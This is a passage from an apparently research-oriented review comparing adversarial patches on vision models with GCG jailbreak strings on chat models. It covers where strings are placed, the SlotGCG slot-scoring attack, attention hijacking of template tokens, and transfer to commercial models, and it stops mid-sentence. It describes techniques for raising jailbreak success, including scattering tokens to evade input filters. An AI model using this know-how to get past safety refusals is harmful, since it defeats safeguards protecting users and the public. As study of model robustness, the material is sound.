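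Attacks that only had to remove the correct label or hide the object worked over a wider range of distances and angles. Their raw success rate can overstate the patch's effect, because a model also misses distant or oblique objects without a patch. Yuan and Zhang therefore subtract the failure rate without a patch and call the difference the attack gain. The gain also fell as the camera moved away from favourable views. In the street scenes it fell unevenly, because a car passes a roadside sign on only one side, and moving the camera one way from the anchor view makes the sign more oblique. The range of views where the patch worked also differed between two detectors tested on the same views. Larger patches succeeded more often but still failed at bad distances and angles.

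Yuan and Zhang trained patches in different ways and tested them all over the same views to find out what widens the range of distances and angles at which a patch works. Without EOT, the patches had almost no success away from the anchor view. Mild random transformations helped a little and strong ones helped a lot, but even stronger ones brought no consistent further gain. Geometric changes (cropping, perspective, rotation, shifting and scaling) produced nearly all of the improvement across viewing angles. Patches trained only with blur, noise and compression, or only with reduced camera resolution, had success rates close to zero at most distances and angles, but combining these changes with the geometric ones extended the range of distances.

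The printability term left the envelope about the same, and the smoothness term gave small gains near the best distances. These comparisons used only rendered scenes, with no printed patches, so they couldn't show any benefit from printable colours. They do show that restricting the colours only slightly weakens the attack and doesn't solve the problem of viewing angle.

It isn't always clear whether adding a transformation has helped. Woo and Lee trained some patches with simulated snow, rain, fog and other weather effects. In tests with the same effects, a roof patch trained this way lowered objectness by 54%, compared with 64% for one trained without weather. They conclude that weather training didn't help, but in their own results the weather-trained patches lowered average precision more in every comparison.

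### Hiding pedestrians

In one of several recent physical tests on person detectors, Bagley and colleagues set up a screen in front of life-size cardboard cut-outs of six celebrities and filmed them from 2 to 9 metres away, from up to 45 degrees to either side and 20 degrees above or below. The screen let them show every patch in exactly the same place, but it also meant they did not test the effects of printing. Their patches, built from flat-coloured regions that should survive shrinking, beat an older design at most distances and angles. The effect generally faded with distance, though with large spikes, and some patches still worked at extreme angles.

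These results are for the detector that the patches were made to fool. Bagley and colleagues also tested other detectors in the physical setting, but write that the results "were not good enough to be reported". The same patches had transferred to some of those detectors when pasted into images, cutting the average precision of one small model from 100% to about 30%. If other researchers also leave out weak physical results, published success rates will be higher than typical ones.

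Some reported results are strongly positive. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026) had volunteers wear a printed patch 24 centimetres square. They ran 20 trials at each combination of three distances (0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres) and three angles (straight on and 30 degrees to either side). They report high success rates at every combination, with the best results from the front and at 1 to 1.5 metres. With only 20 trials per combination, the standard error of each success rate can be as large as 11 percentage points. Most pedestrians are also much farther than 1.5 metres from a street camera or a moving car.

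In *AdvSerial*, Huang, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested more realistic distances and camera heights, but their pattern covered a whole garment, which gives the attack far more area than a single patch. They optimised the pattern on computer-rendered people in many poses, including sequences of consecutive frames, then filmed people wearing it with cameras mounted 3 metres up indoors and 5 metres up outdoors. In ten videos, the detector they had optimised against found people in ordinary clothes 100% of the time. It found people in the adversarial garment 8.7% of the time when they stood still, 15.8% when they ran and 35.6% when they walked. Huang and colleagues think that moving limbs cover parts of the pattern and expose parts of the body that the detector can still recognise. On two older detectors, the garment worked from most sides but almost never from a few directions behind the person.

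They also ran simulated tests in different weather, with the camera looking steeply down from 8 to 12 metres away. A garment made against the YOLOv5 detector hid people in 34.6% of sunny images and 66.7% of clear night images. But the detector also missed people without the garment in 5.6% of the sunny images and 30.6% of the night ones, so the garment raised the miss rate by 29 points in sun and 36 at night.

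### Traffic signs in commercial cars

In 2019, *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* reported the first successful physical attack on a commercial traffic-sign system. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) ran the broadest test since then in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*. They drove four popular car models from 2023 and 2024 past printed stop signs and speed-limit signs on a rooftop car park. The signs carried patches meant to hide them, made with three published methods against openly available detectors. The researchers tested 30 combinations of car, sign and attack three times each. Twenty-eight never worked, and the other two, which were stop-sign attacks on the same car model, worked every time. The overall success rate was 6.67%, whereas the original papers had reported an average of 51.6% when they tried their attacks on detection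 models the patches weren't made for.

Wang and colleagues think one reason is that some cars store the signs they detect. They showed each car a sign for one second and then hid it for a minute. Three of the four models kept the sign in memory until they had driven past its position. A patch meant to hide a sign from such a car has to work throughout the approach, because a single detection defeats it. An attacker who wants the car to detect a sign that isn't there needs to succeed only once.

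They estimate the chance of hiding a sign by dividing the approach into $m$ stretches, each just long enough for the car to memorise what it detects, and multiplying the success rates $f_j$ for each stretch:

$$P(\text{hidden})\approx\prod_{j=1}^{m} f_j .$$

They applied this to printed patches filmed outdoors, this time attacking research detectors whose details the attacker knew. A version of the stop-sign stickers from 2017 hid the sign in essentially all frames from 20 to 30 metres away. Its success rate fell to 65% between 15 and 20 metres, 24% between 10 and 15, and 10% between 5 and 10, then rose to 42% within 5 metres. The average success rate is 56.8%, but the estimated chance of hiding the sign for the whole approach is only 6.6%. That estimate treats the stretches as independent, so it will be too low if the patch tends to succeed or fail on an entire drive.

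Sign memorisation doesn't explain every failed attack on the commercial cars. All six attacks failed on the one car model that didn't memorise signs, and the only model the patches fooled did memorise them. The patches' poor transfer from research detectors to the cars' own software probably explains much of the rest.

The stop-sign patch's success rate averaged 56.8%, but the patch nearly always worked beyond 20 metres and mostly failed within 15. Across these studies, attackers could rely on invariance only for the kinds of change they had included in training, and only up to a point. For an adversarial string, the corresponding conditions include the slot it occupies, the text around it and the chat template. Optimising a string only at the end of requests doesn't prepare it for other slots, and a success rate averaged over slots won't show where it fails.

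## Does a jailbreak string still work when it is moved?

GCG attacks normally put the string at the end of the request, partly because this takes less compute. A chat model processes text from left to right, so the software can process the request once and reuse that work while GCG tries thousands of candidate strings after it. With the string at the front, the model has to process the whole request again for every new candidate. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, ran attacks at the front with only one random seed because they took so much more compute.

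Moving a string also changes what the model computes from it, because the model builds its internal representation of each token from only that token and the ones before it. When the string follows the request, the request influences how the model processes it. Moving the string to the front removes that influence, and the string then influences how the model processes the request. Moving a patch across a photograph changes its surroundings but does not reverse the direction of influence in this way.

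Two 2026 studies examine placement directly. Eddoubi and colleagues moved finished strings, while Jeong and colleagues searched for the slots where an attack works best. Only the first study tests whether a string is location-invariant.

### The same strings at the front and at the end

Eddoubi and colleagues tested five open chat models with about 7 billion parameters each: Llama 2, Vicuna, and one model each from the Mistral, DeepSeek and Qwen series. They drew 100 harmful requests at random from AdvBench, a standard test set. For each model, they ran GCG once with the string at the front and once with it at the end, then tested the finished strings in both places. GPT-4 graded the replies from 1 to 5, and only a 5, meaning full compliance, counted as a success.

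| Model | Made for the front, tested there | Same strings, front or end | Made for the end, tested there | Same strings, front or end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 10% | 15% | 11% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5 | 60% | 61% | 45% | 46% |
| Mistral | 71% | 80% | 94% | 94% |
| Llama 2 | 35% | 36% | 40% | 41% |
| Vicuna | 83% | 99% | 91% | 97% |

Neither the front nor the end is best for every model. On Mistral, the string works better at the end by 23 points, far more than chance would produce with 100 requests. On Qwen, it works better at the front by 15 points, about two standard errors. The other three gaps are small.

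In the "front or end" columns, a request counts as broken if the string worked in at least one of the two places. The Vicuna strings made for the front worked there on 83 requests and in at least one place on 99, so on 16 requests they worked only at the end. Eddoubi and colleagues don't report how many of the other 83 requests the strings also broke at the end. It could be all or none of them, so the strings' success rate at the end could be anything from 16% to 99%.

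The same gap is clearer for Mistral. Its strings made for the end of the prompt score 94% in both columns, so none of the six that failed there worked when moved to the front. The scores don't show whether the 94 that succeeded at the end also worked at the front.

These results show that some failed attacks succeed after the string is moved, but they don't show how often a successful attack keeps working. Two printed examples use strings made for the front. One failed at the front and worked at the end, while the other worked at the front but the model refused when it came at the end.

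Counting both places also gives the attacker a second try, which would help even if the string stayed in the same place. On Llama 2, Jeong and colleagues ran ordinary GCG with five random seeds and got success rates between 44% and 68%. The one-point gains on Llama 2 and Qwen are negligible next to that spread. Eddoubi and colleagues also point out that once both places count, strings made for the front overtake the others on Vicuna and DeepSeek, by two requests and three requests respectively.

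### Moving a string to another model as well

The effects were larger when strings made on one model were tried on another. Vicuna was the easiest target. The table splits each result into requests that succeeded with the string in its original place and those that succeeded only after the string was moved.

| Strings made on | Made for the front: worked there | Worked only at the end | Made for the end: worked there | Worked only at the front |
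|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 53% | 7% | 25% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5 | 48% | 4% | 15% | 37% |
| Mistral | 52% | 9% | 19% | 44% |
| Llama 2 | 54% | 7% | 24% | 49% |

The 73% that Llama 2 strings reached on Vicuna is the sum of the last two figures in the bottom row. Testing those strings only at the end, as is usual, would have given 24%.

Vicuna seems vulnerable to almost any string borrowed from another model when the string is placed at the front of the prompt. Strings made for the front of another model's prompt worked there on about half of the requests. Strings made for the end of another model's prompt worked there on at least 36% to 49%. The true figures may be higher because some strings that worked at the end may also have worked at the front. On Vicuna, a string's placement mattered more than the position it was made for.

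Eddoubi and colleagues report no control with random tokens at the front of a Vicuna prompt, so some of the 49 points may be an effect of putting any gibberish before a request.

Moving the string mattered less on the other targets. On Mistral, borrowed strings had success rates of 31% to 59% when success in either place counted, and the move accounted for 6 to 15 percentage points of that. On DeepSeek, the rates were 12% to 28%, and the move accounted for 2 to 9 points. Borrowed strings almost never worked on Qwen or Llama 2 in either place.

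### Three ways to count success over slots

These results call for three separate measures. Let $S_i(s)=1$ if one fixed string succeeds on request $i$ when inserted at slot $s$, and 0 if it fails. With $n$ requests and $N_i$ slots in request $i$,

$$\text{mean}=\frac1n\sum_i\frac1{N_i}\sum_s S_i(s),\qquad \text{any}=\frac1n\sum_i\max_s S_i(s),\qquad \text{all}=\frac1n\sum_i\min_s S_i(s).$$

The mean is the success rate at a randomly chosen slot. "Any" is the share of requests on which the string works in at least one slot, and "all" is the share on which it works in every slot. The mean lies between the other two or equals both.

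Suppose three invented strings are each tested on ten requests with four slots per request, and each succeeds in 20 of the 40 trials:

| String | Where it succeeds | Mean | Any | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | in all four slots of five requests, never in the other five | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| B | in two slots of every request | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| C | in four slots of two requests, two slots of four, one slot of four | 50% | 100% | 20% |

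String A fails on half the requests, and moving it never changes the outcome, so it is perfectly location-invariant. String B has the same mean success rate, but it fails in two slots on every request and works in the rest, so an attacker who can try all the slots always succeeds. The three numbers don't show whether the same two slots fail each time. To show that, a researcher has to publish a success rate for each slot.

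The relevant figure for a jailbreaker, who can choose the slot, is "any". For someone who plants text in a document and can't choose the slot, it is the mean, or "all" if the attack must not fail.

The "any" rate also rises with the number of slots tried. If a string had an independent 10% chance of working in each slot, it would work in at least one slot in 69% of ten-token requests, which have eleven slots, and in 89% of twenty-token requests. Its chance of working in every slot would be practically zero. An "any" rate therefore means little without the number of slots.

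Eddoubi and colleagues report how often an attack works in at least one of two slots ("any"). Their figures imply that, for the Vicuna strings made for the front, the mean success rate over the two slots is between 49.5% and 91%, and the rate of success in both slots ("all") is between 0% and 83%. They must already have the replies needed to calculate the exact values.

### Trying every slot

Jeong and colleagues tested whether the end of the prompt is the best place to attack. For each of 50 AdvBench requests, they put five adversarial tokens into one slot, ran a short GCG search against Llama 2, and recorded the final loss, which is lower when the attack is closer to succeeding. They repeated this with a new search for every other slot in the request.

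The best slot varied a lot between requests, and it was never the end. A twelve-token request has thirteen slots. If all thirteen were equally good, the end would come first by chance in about four of the 50 requests, and there would be only a 2% chance of it never coming first. So the end is probably a worse-than-average place for a short string on Llama 2. But it could still have been second best every time, so a count of winners doesn't show how much worse the end is than the best slot.

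The scan also measured loss rather than harmful replies, and it used a quarter as many adversarial tokens as the full attack. Eddoubi and colleagues found that their strings worked slightly better on Llama 2 at the end than at the front. The scan doesn't contradict this, because the best slots may lie somewhere in between.

### Scoring slots by attention

Running a separate search in every slot is too slow for a practical attack, so Jeong and colleagues found a shortcut using the model's attention weights. Each layer of a language model contains several attention heads. For every token, a head divides a total weight of 1 among that token and the earlier ones, then combines information from them in those proportions.

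Their Vulnerable Slot Score adds up the weights running from the template tokens after the user's message to the tokens inserted at a slot:

$$\mathrm{VSS}_s=\frac1k\sum_{\ell}\sum_{h}\sum_{c}\sum_{a}A^{(\ell,h)}_{c,a}.$$

Here $A^{(\ell,h)}_{c,a}$ is the weight that head $h$ in layer $\ell$ gives to inserted token $a$ when it processes template token $c$, and $k$ is the number of tokens inserted at slot $s$. The sum covers only the upper half of the layers. It uses template tokens because Ben-Tov and colleagues found that successful strings "hijack" those tokens, supplying most of the information that reaches them.

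The attack, *SlotGCG*, puts a filler token in every slot and scores all the slots in a single run of the model, which takes about a fifth of a second. It then divides the adversarial tokens among the slots by score, and GCG optimises the tokens without moving them.

Two correlations support the score. After optimisation, slots whose tokens received more attention tended to have a lower loss. The scores before optimisation also correlated with those afterwards, with coefficients between 0.4 and 0.9 for most requests. Jeong and colleagues conclude that the weak slots are a property of the request and don't arise during the search.

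That conclusion is plausible, but the second correlation doesn't fully support it. The correlation shows that attention to a slot persists, and a slot can keep receiving attention without being easy to attack. The correlations also vary widely. Early scores account for 81% of the variation in later ones at a correlation of 0.9, but only 16% at 0.4, so the single quick run is a rough guide for some requests.

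### How much the choice of slots gains

Jeong and colleagues compared the full attack with ordinary GCG on six models, using 50 AdvBench requests. People checked the replies that GPT-4 had judged harmful.

| Model | GCG at the end | GCG with scored slots |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7B | 52% | 80% |
| Llama 2, 13B | 58% | 78% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 56% | 82% |
| Mistral, 7B | 86% | 86% |
| Vicuna, 7B | 80% | 86% |
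| Qwen2.5, 7B | 68% | 68% |

Jeong and colleagues applied the same idea to three improved versions of GCG. Their abstract reports a gain of 14%, which is an average in percentage points over the four methods and six models. The gain comes entirely from the Llama models, where the twelve comparisons average 27 points. The other twelve, on Mistral, Vicuna and Qwen, average almost exactly zero. Mistral and Vicuna left little room for improvement, but Qwen left more, and ordinary GCG gained nothing there.

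The improvement is solid on Llama 2, where the new attack succeeded on 70% to 86% of requests over five random seeds, and its worst run beat the best run of ordinary GCG. It also averaged about 40 steps to a success, compared with 138 for GCG. The human check matters for the other models. On Qwen, GPT-4 alone would have judged 98% of attacks successful with or without scored slots, 30 points more than the human judges did.

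It's harder to say why the attack gains. *SlotGCG* changes the places of the tokens, but it also breaks up a single block and scatters the pieces through the request. In the printed examples, inserted tokens even split some of the request's own words. This may make the harmful request harder for the model to recognise, whichever slots the attacker picks. (Scattered tokens are also harder for some input filters to remove.)

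To further support their explanation, Jeong and colleagues scattered 20 random, unoptimised tokens according to the slot scores. This changed Llama 2's first output token more than putting the same tokens at the end did, but garbling the request could also have that effect. Replies often went off topic when the tokens were spread too evenly over the slots, which is some evidence that the scores themselves matter. A cleaner test would put the whole block into the best-scoring slot and compare its success rate with that of the same-sized block at the end.

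### A search for good places is not invariance

For each request, *SlotGCG* chooses a layout and then fits the tokens to it. This is location optimisation, like the traffic-sign attack by Rao and colleagues. Jeong and colleagues never test a finished string in a different slot, so we can't calculate any of the three measures from their results.

Even the scan of every slot doesn't show whether a string still works when moved, because the tokens were optimised afresh in each slot. It shows which slots are easy to attack with a string made for them. A slot could work well for such a string and badly for one made three words further on, or the reverse.

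The missing experiment is to test the string made for each slot in all the others. A ten-token request would give a grid of 11 strings by 11 slots, or 121 tests, with no further optimisation. The rows would show how invariant each string is, and the columns would show which slots are weak regardless of where the string was made to go. Eddoubi and colleagues tested the four corners of this grid but merged the results in each row.

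An attacker who wants an invariant string would also have to optimise for invariance. The strings in both studies, like image attacks made without EOT, were not optimised this way, so there was no reason to expect them to work after being moved. It is mildly surprising that some work in two places anyway, but this is weak evidence of the success rate that a string trained on many slots could reach.

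Jeong and colleagues have a version that reuses the same tokens on many requests. It learns one sequence of tokens and one set of relative positions, then scales the positions to the length of each new request. A token placed halfway through a short request is also placed halfway through a long one. This tests universality, since the request changes while the relative positions stay the same. After training on 50 requests with Vicuna, the sequence worked on 63% of 388 other requests to the same model, compared with 70% for a universal string placed at the end.

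### Prefixes that work with little attention

The attention measurements in the two studies are hard to reconcile. Eddoubi and colleagues took successful attacks and measured, layer by layer, the average attention from the reply's tokens to the adversarial string and to the harmful request. When the string was at the end, it received more attention than the request in the later layers, which agrees with earlier work on such strings. When the string was at the front, the request received more attention in most layers, although the attacks had worked. The trend was the same in all five models. Some of the earlier layers gave the string more weight, but not in every case.

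A score based on the upper half of the layers could therefore miss a good slot at the front. This is a practical concern on Qwen, where strings made for the front succeeded more often than strings made for the end. However, the studies measure different things, since Eddoubi and colleagues start from the reply tokens, while the slot score starts from the template tokens before the reply. The score also compares slots only with one another, so a slot can rank high even if the request receives more attention than all of them. Nobody has computed both quantities on the same attacks.

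In Jeong and colleagues' data, too, higher attention is only part of the explanation. Average attention per slot was only 6% higher with *SlotGCG* than with ordinary GCG. The larger difference was that attention was spread more evenly, with a standard deviation across slots about a fifth lower. High late-layer attention may be a useful sign of a vulnerable slot, at least on Llama models, but an attack can evidently succeed without it. Eddoubi and colleagues suggest examining the internal signals that lead a model to refuse, as well as attention.

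### Longer inputs

AdvBench requests are usually a single sentence, so the front and the end are perhaps a dozen tokens apart. Over longer distances, attacks seem to work much better at the end. He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, attacked Pythia-1.4B, a small language model they had trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The reviews were between 100 and 1,000 tokens long. Ten tokens optimised at the end changed the model's classification of 97% of reviews, compared with 58% for ten tokens placed nine tenths of the way through and 26% for ten tokens at the front.

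He and colleagues attribute the order to how the classifier works. It classifies text using its representation of the last token, which earlier tokens can influence only through attention. A chat model also begins its reply from the last token, but fixed template tokens always separate that token from the user's text, and the reply continues for many more tokens. The classifier results therefore may not carry over to jailbreaks in detail.

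Distance also mattered in a test on programming assistants. *Context-Based Adversarial Attacks on AI Code Generators* (2026) reports that adversarial tokens had a success rate of 62.1% when they were 10 to 50 places before the code the model was about to write, 38.5% at 100 to 200 places and 22.7% beyond 300. Tokens just before the code received 2.3 times as much attention as the most distant ones. But tokens among the first 50 of the prompt had a success rate of 48.3%, so the decline wasn't steady across the whole input.

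A defence can also depend on where the adversarial string appears. Howe and colleagues trained Pythia classifiers of many sizes, up to about 12 billion parameters, on examples with adversarial strings at the end. They then attacked the models with strings optimised for other positions. On a spam-detection task, the larger models kept most of their protection when the string came nine tenths of the way through the text, while smaller models kept less. The protection did not carry over reliably to strings at the front at any model size. A classifier that looks robust in the usual test may have learned to resist strings only near the end.

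### Larger and newer models

The largest chat model used to optimise strings in either of the two placement studies was Llama 2 13B, from 2023. Nobody seems to have published a replication of either study, or tested a fixed string at successive positions in prompts to a much larger chat model.

The closest test is a transfer experiment by Jeong and colleagues, who tried universal sequences trained on Vicuna against commercial models. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, the scored slots raised ordinary GCG's success rate from 3% to 51%. On GPT-4o they raised it from 0% to 1.8%, and on Gemini 2.5 Pro from 0% to 3.6%. The best of the four methods reached 6.7% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The sequences had to work on a new model as well as in new places, so these low rates can't show how much placement would matter for an attacker who optimised strings directly on a stronger model.

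## Why can one patch or one string override the rest of the input?

A photograph usually contains several things, but ImageNet gives it only one correct label. Brown and colleagues argued that a classifier trained on such data has to find the most "salient" item in the picture and name it, and that a patch overrides the rest of the picture by being much more salient than any real object. This explanation fits the banana photograph, where adding their sticker changed the label to "toaster" although the banana was still in full view.

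They also predicted from this that a toaster patch would add a toaster to an object detector's output and leave the other detections unchanged, because a detector can report several objects.

### Is the patch the most salient thing in view?

Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg (2018) tested the conjecture in *LaVAN*. They made patches for 14 target classes, each covering about 2% of the image. In their stronger setting, patch pixels could take values that no real image contains. They slid each patch from this setting across 100 test images, and on average the target class got a probability of at least 0.9 at 83% of positions.

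They then used gradients to find which pixels the network depended on. They changed all the pixels of an attacked picture in small steps until the right label came back, and added up the changes at each pixel. Many of the changes fell outside the patch, on features of the real object, and in some pictures hardly any fell inside it. This suggests that the patch did not capture everything the network responded to.

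This is weaker evidence against the conjecture than it seems. A gradient shows which pixels would most easily change the output, which aren't necessarily the pixels that produced it. If a patch has a very large effect, a small change to it may leave most of that effect in place, so strengthening the real object can be the easier way to restore the right label.

Heat maps that mark the important regions of a picture can mislead too. *Fooling Network Interpretation in Image Classification* (2018) describes universal patches that change the label but are not highlighted by Grad-CAM, a common type of heat map. The defence in *Jujutsu* (2021) relies on heat maps to find patches, on the reasoning that a patch strong enough to override any picture should show up as a dense bright region. That may hold for ordinary patches, but evidently not for patches made to avoid being highlighted.

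A patch doesn't have to be an exaggerated picture of its target, so a reading of the conjecture that requires this is wrong, or at least too narrow. *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools* (2021) reports universal patches that push other pictures towards the target class, although the network doesn't assign the patches to that class when they're shown alone.

### One large value can decide an average

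Measurements inside the network give clearer evidence. A convolutional network turns a picture into a coarse grid of feature vectors, each of which mainly describes the area around one place. Many networks then average these vectors, a step called global average pooling, and classify the result. The score for class $y$ is

$$F(y)=\frac1N\sum_u f_u\cdot w_y+b_y,$$

where $f_u$ is the feature vector in grid cell $u$, $N$ is the number of cells, and $w_y$ and $b_y$ are the learned weights and constant for that class.

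Suppose the grid has 49 cells. Forty-eight of them each add 2 to the total for "banana", and the one under the patch adds 100 to the total for "toaster". Toaster wins by 100 to 96, whichever cell the patch is in.

Yu, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Defending against Universal Adversarial Patches by Clipping Feature Norms*, found this pattern in ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network. They placed a patch covering 5% of the picture at random locations and measured

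$$R=\frac{\max_u\|\hat f_u-f_u\|}{\operatorname{mean}_u\|f_u\|},$$

where $f_u$ and $\hat f_u$ are the feature vectors without and with the patch. So $R$ compares the largest change that the patch makes in any cell with the average length of a clean vector. They estimated that a successful patch needs an $R$ of at least 2.2, because it strongly affects only a few cells and has to outweigh all the others. In 99.2% of the test pictures, $R$ was above that value. The derivation makes idealised assumptions about how well both the network and the patch are optimised, so the measurements are more convincing than the bound. Yu and colleagues also capped the length of the vectors, which made the patches less effective. The long vectors are therefore part of the cause.

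*PatchGuard* (Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2020) examined what each cell would predict by itself. On ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, a patch covering 3% of the pixels raised the share of cells with a wrong prediction from 15% to 56%. The network misclassified 99.1% of the attacked pictures, even though 44% of the cells still predicted the right class. The patch also tended to produce extremely large scores for the wrong class.

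A second reported weakness is that each cell of ResNet-50 can draw on an area of 483 by 483 pixels, which is larger than the whole picture. A patch can therefore reach most cells from almost anywhere, although its influence on a cell falls off quickly with distance from the centre of that cell's area.

These results support the conjecture's claim about dominance, if "salient" means that one region contributes far more to the average than the others. They don't test whether training with single labels causes this dominance.

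### Why convolutional networks favour movable patches

A convolution applies the same small set of weights, a filter, at every place in the picture. In one dimension, its output at place $u$ is

$$(w*x)(u)=\sum_k w(k)\,x(u+k),$$

where $x$ is the input and $w$ the filter. Shifting the input by some distance shifts the output by the same distance, a property called translation equivariance. Average pooling then adds up the outputs from all the places, and a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms. A pattern that triggers a strong response in one corner will therefore do so in another, and the response will count just as much there.

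Real convolutional networks don't treat every position in a picture exactly alike. Many skip pixels as they move a filter across the picture, so they respond to a shifted patch in exactly the same way only for certain shifts. The blank padding around the picture also makes its edges different. Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, attacked small ResNets at each position separately. The attacks succeeded more often in the centre than near the edges, even in photographs with the main object in a corner. Gu and colleagues suggest that central pixels influence more of the network.

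Equivariance also concerns a shift of the whole picture, while an attacker moves only the patch, which changes what surrounds it. When Karmon and colleagues fitted a patch to one picture and one location, moving it by a single pixel brought back the original label. The patch worked in another picture only if they copied a border of the original picture along with it. In the same network, patches they optimised over random pictures and locations worked at most positions. Convolution and pooling make a movable patch possible, but the attacker still has to optimise the patch over many locations.

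### Vision transformers

A vision transformer handles a picture much as a language model handles text. It cuts the picture into square tiles, typically 196 tiles of 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each into a token that also carries information about its position. *Patch-Fool* (2022) compares the role of a tile to that of a word. The tokens then exchange information through attention. The weight that token $i$ gives to token $j$ is

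$$\alpha_{ij}=\frac{e^{z_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{z_{ik}}},$$

where $z_{ij}$ measures how well a "query" vector computed from token $i$ matches a "key" vector computed from token $j$.

The attention weights add up to 1, so a tile can gain weight only if others lose it. Suppose 195 tiles have a match score of 0. If the last tile has a score of 6, it gets 67% of the weight, and with a score of 10 it gets 99%. In average pooling, a patch has to outweigh the other cells, but with attention it can also shrink their contributions to almost nothing.

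Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022) explain in *Give Me Your Attention* how one tile can draw the attention of all the others. When queries form one cluster and keys another, moving a single key towards the queries improves its match with nearly all of them. Large weights and long vectors make this easier, and trained vision transformers tend to have both. Ordinary attacks make little use of this weakness because the gradient through the attention weights is typically about twenty times smaller than the gradient through the tokens' content.

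Lovisotto and colleagues therefore optimised the match scores directly. With patches covering 0.5% of the picture, they reduced one vision transformer's accuracy to 0%. They also cut the mean average precision of DETR, an object detector that uses attention, to below 3%. In their example, the patch stops DETR from detecting the other objects in the scene, the opposite of what Brown and colleagues predicted for detectors. But these patches were designed to capture attention, so an ordinary toaster patch might still behave as predicted.

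Gu and colleagues compared DeiT-small, a vision transformer, with a ResNet-50 of similar size that they had trained in the same way. Replacing one tile with an adversarial patch changed the label of 61.5% of pictures on the transformer and 30.6% on the ResNet. When ordinary damage such as noise or blur affected 96 tiles, the transformer made fewer errors than the ResNet (7.4% against 18.2%). They attribute this to attention, which can ignore ordinary damage but which an attacker can draw to a chosen tile. In support of this, a network that uses the same kind of tiles without attention was about as robust as the ResNet, and so was Swin, which limits attention to small neighbourhoods.

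Attacks made for each position worked about equally well all over the picture on the transformers. Moving a finished patch was another matter:

| Network | Original place | Moved 1 pixel | Moved 16 pixels | Moved 32 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 30.6% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| DeiT-small | 61.5% | 0.3% | 8.4% | 4.3% |
| ResNet-18 | 39.4% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| DeiT-tiny | 63.3% | 2.5% | 29.2% | 18.2% |

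A shift of 16 pixels puts the patch exactly on the next tile, so its pixels still form a single token, while a shift of one pixel spreads them over two tiles. Gu and colleagues call the aligned patches "highly effective". That overstates the result for DeiT-small, where the success rate fell from 61.5% to 8.4%, although they had not optimised the patches to work in new positions. Text has no close counterpart to the one-pixel shift because an attacker inserts whole tokens, although joining a string to its neighbours can change how the tokenizer splits it.

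### How a string takes over the end of the prompt

Chat models use the same kind of attention, and Ben-Tov and colleagues studied how GCG strings exploit it, mainly in Google's 2-billion-parameter chat model Gemma 2. They ran GCG separately on 300 harmful requests and collected 1,200 strings, some from intermediate steps of the search. They then paired each string with 741 harmful instructions, making nearly 900,000 prompts. Although GCG had fitted each string to a single request, most strings worked on more than 2% of the instructions, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%.

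A string at the end of a request can influence the reply by two routes. It can change the model's representation of the chat template tokens that follow it, or it can influence the reply directly when the model attends to it while writing. Ben-Tov and colleagues blocked attention along one route at a time in 1,000 successful attacks. Blocking the template route consistently made the attacks fail, while blocking the direct route only occasionally made a difference.

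The template route seems to do more than get the model to begin with "Sure". When researchers started the reply with an affirmative opening themselves and blocked the route again, over 60% of the attacks still failed for most strings. They also took failed attacks and copied in what the template tokens had received through attention during a successful attack on the same instruction. Most of the failed attacks then succeeded.

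To measure how much the string contributes, they split up what attention adds to the last template token. Let $y_i$ be the vector that token $i$ adds in a given layer, which is its content after a learned transformation, multiplied by its attention weight and summed over the attention heads. With $y=\sum_i y_i$ as the total, the dominance of a group of tokens $\mathcal T$ is

$$D_{\mathcal T}=\frac{\big\langle \sum_{i\in\mathcal T}y_i,\;y\big\rangle}{\|y\|^2},$$

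where the angle brackets stand for the dot product. The score counts only the part of a contribution that points in the same direction as the total. For example, if the string adds $(3,1)$ and all the other tokens together add $(1,-1)$, the total is $(4,0)$. The string's dominance is then $12/16$, or 0.75, and the rest of the prompt has the remaining 0.25.

Across the upper half of the layers, GCG strings had more than 1.5 times the dominance of other suffixes, which included random words, irrelevant facts, style instructions and a handwritten jailbreak. Successful attacks also strongly reduced the contribution of the harmful request. In one example, that contribution started to fade after about the seventh layer.

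Strings that worked on more instructions tended to be more dominant. Across 350 strings, the rank correlation between universality and dominance was 0.55 in layer 20, where the link was among the strongest. In a smaller test on Qwen2.5, the correlation reached 0.62 in the best layer. The link also held when dominance was measured only on prompts that the model had refused, so it isn't just a by-product of success. But with a correlation of 0.55, dominance accounts for only about 30% of the variation in universality rank.

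Two experiments that changed the mechanism give better evidence that dominance is a cause. In the first, Ben-Tov and colleagues added a term to GCG's loss that rewards attention from the template tokens to the string. In the second, they took the contributions from the user's text to the template tokens and scaled the 1% with the highest attention weights down to a tenth of their size.

| Model | Average universality, ordinary GCG | With the attention term | Attack success before scaling down | After scaling down |
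|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 11.2% | 20.9% | 60.0% | 9.3% |
| Llama 3.1 | 2.1% | 9.5% | 60.0% | 23.7% |
| Qwen2.5 | 35.1% | 38.6% | 60.0% | 16.3% |

The reported gain in universality is up to fivefold. The largest increase was about 4.5 times, on Llama 3.1, where ordinary strings hardly generalised, while the increase on Qwen was only 10%. Scaling down cut attack success by more than half on all three models and lowered scores on two standard tests of usefulness by at most about two percentage points. The starting success rate is always 60% because the mix of prompts was chosen to produce it. The attacks were existing strings that had not been optimised against the change.

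*Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) reports a similar pattern in the averaged attention maps of three chat models. Jailbreak prompts changed attention in particular places rather than everywhere.

### The refusal direction

If the request contributes little to the template tokens, they may also carry less of the information that leads a model to refuse. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found a way to measure this. They took the model's internal activations at the last token of many prompts and subtracted one average from another:

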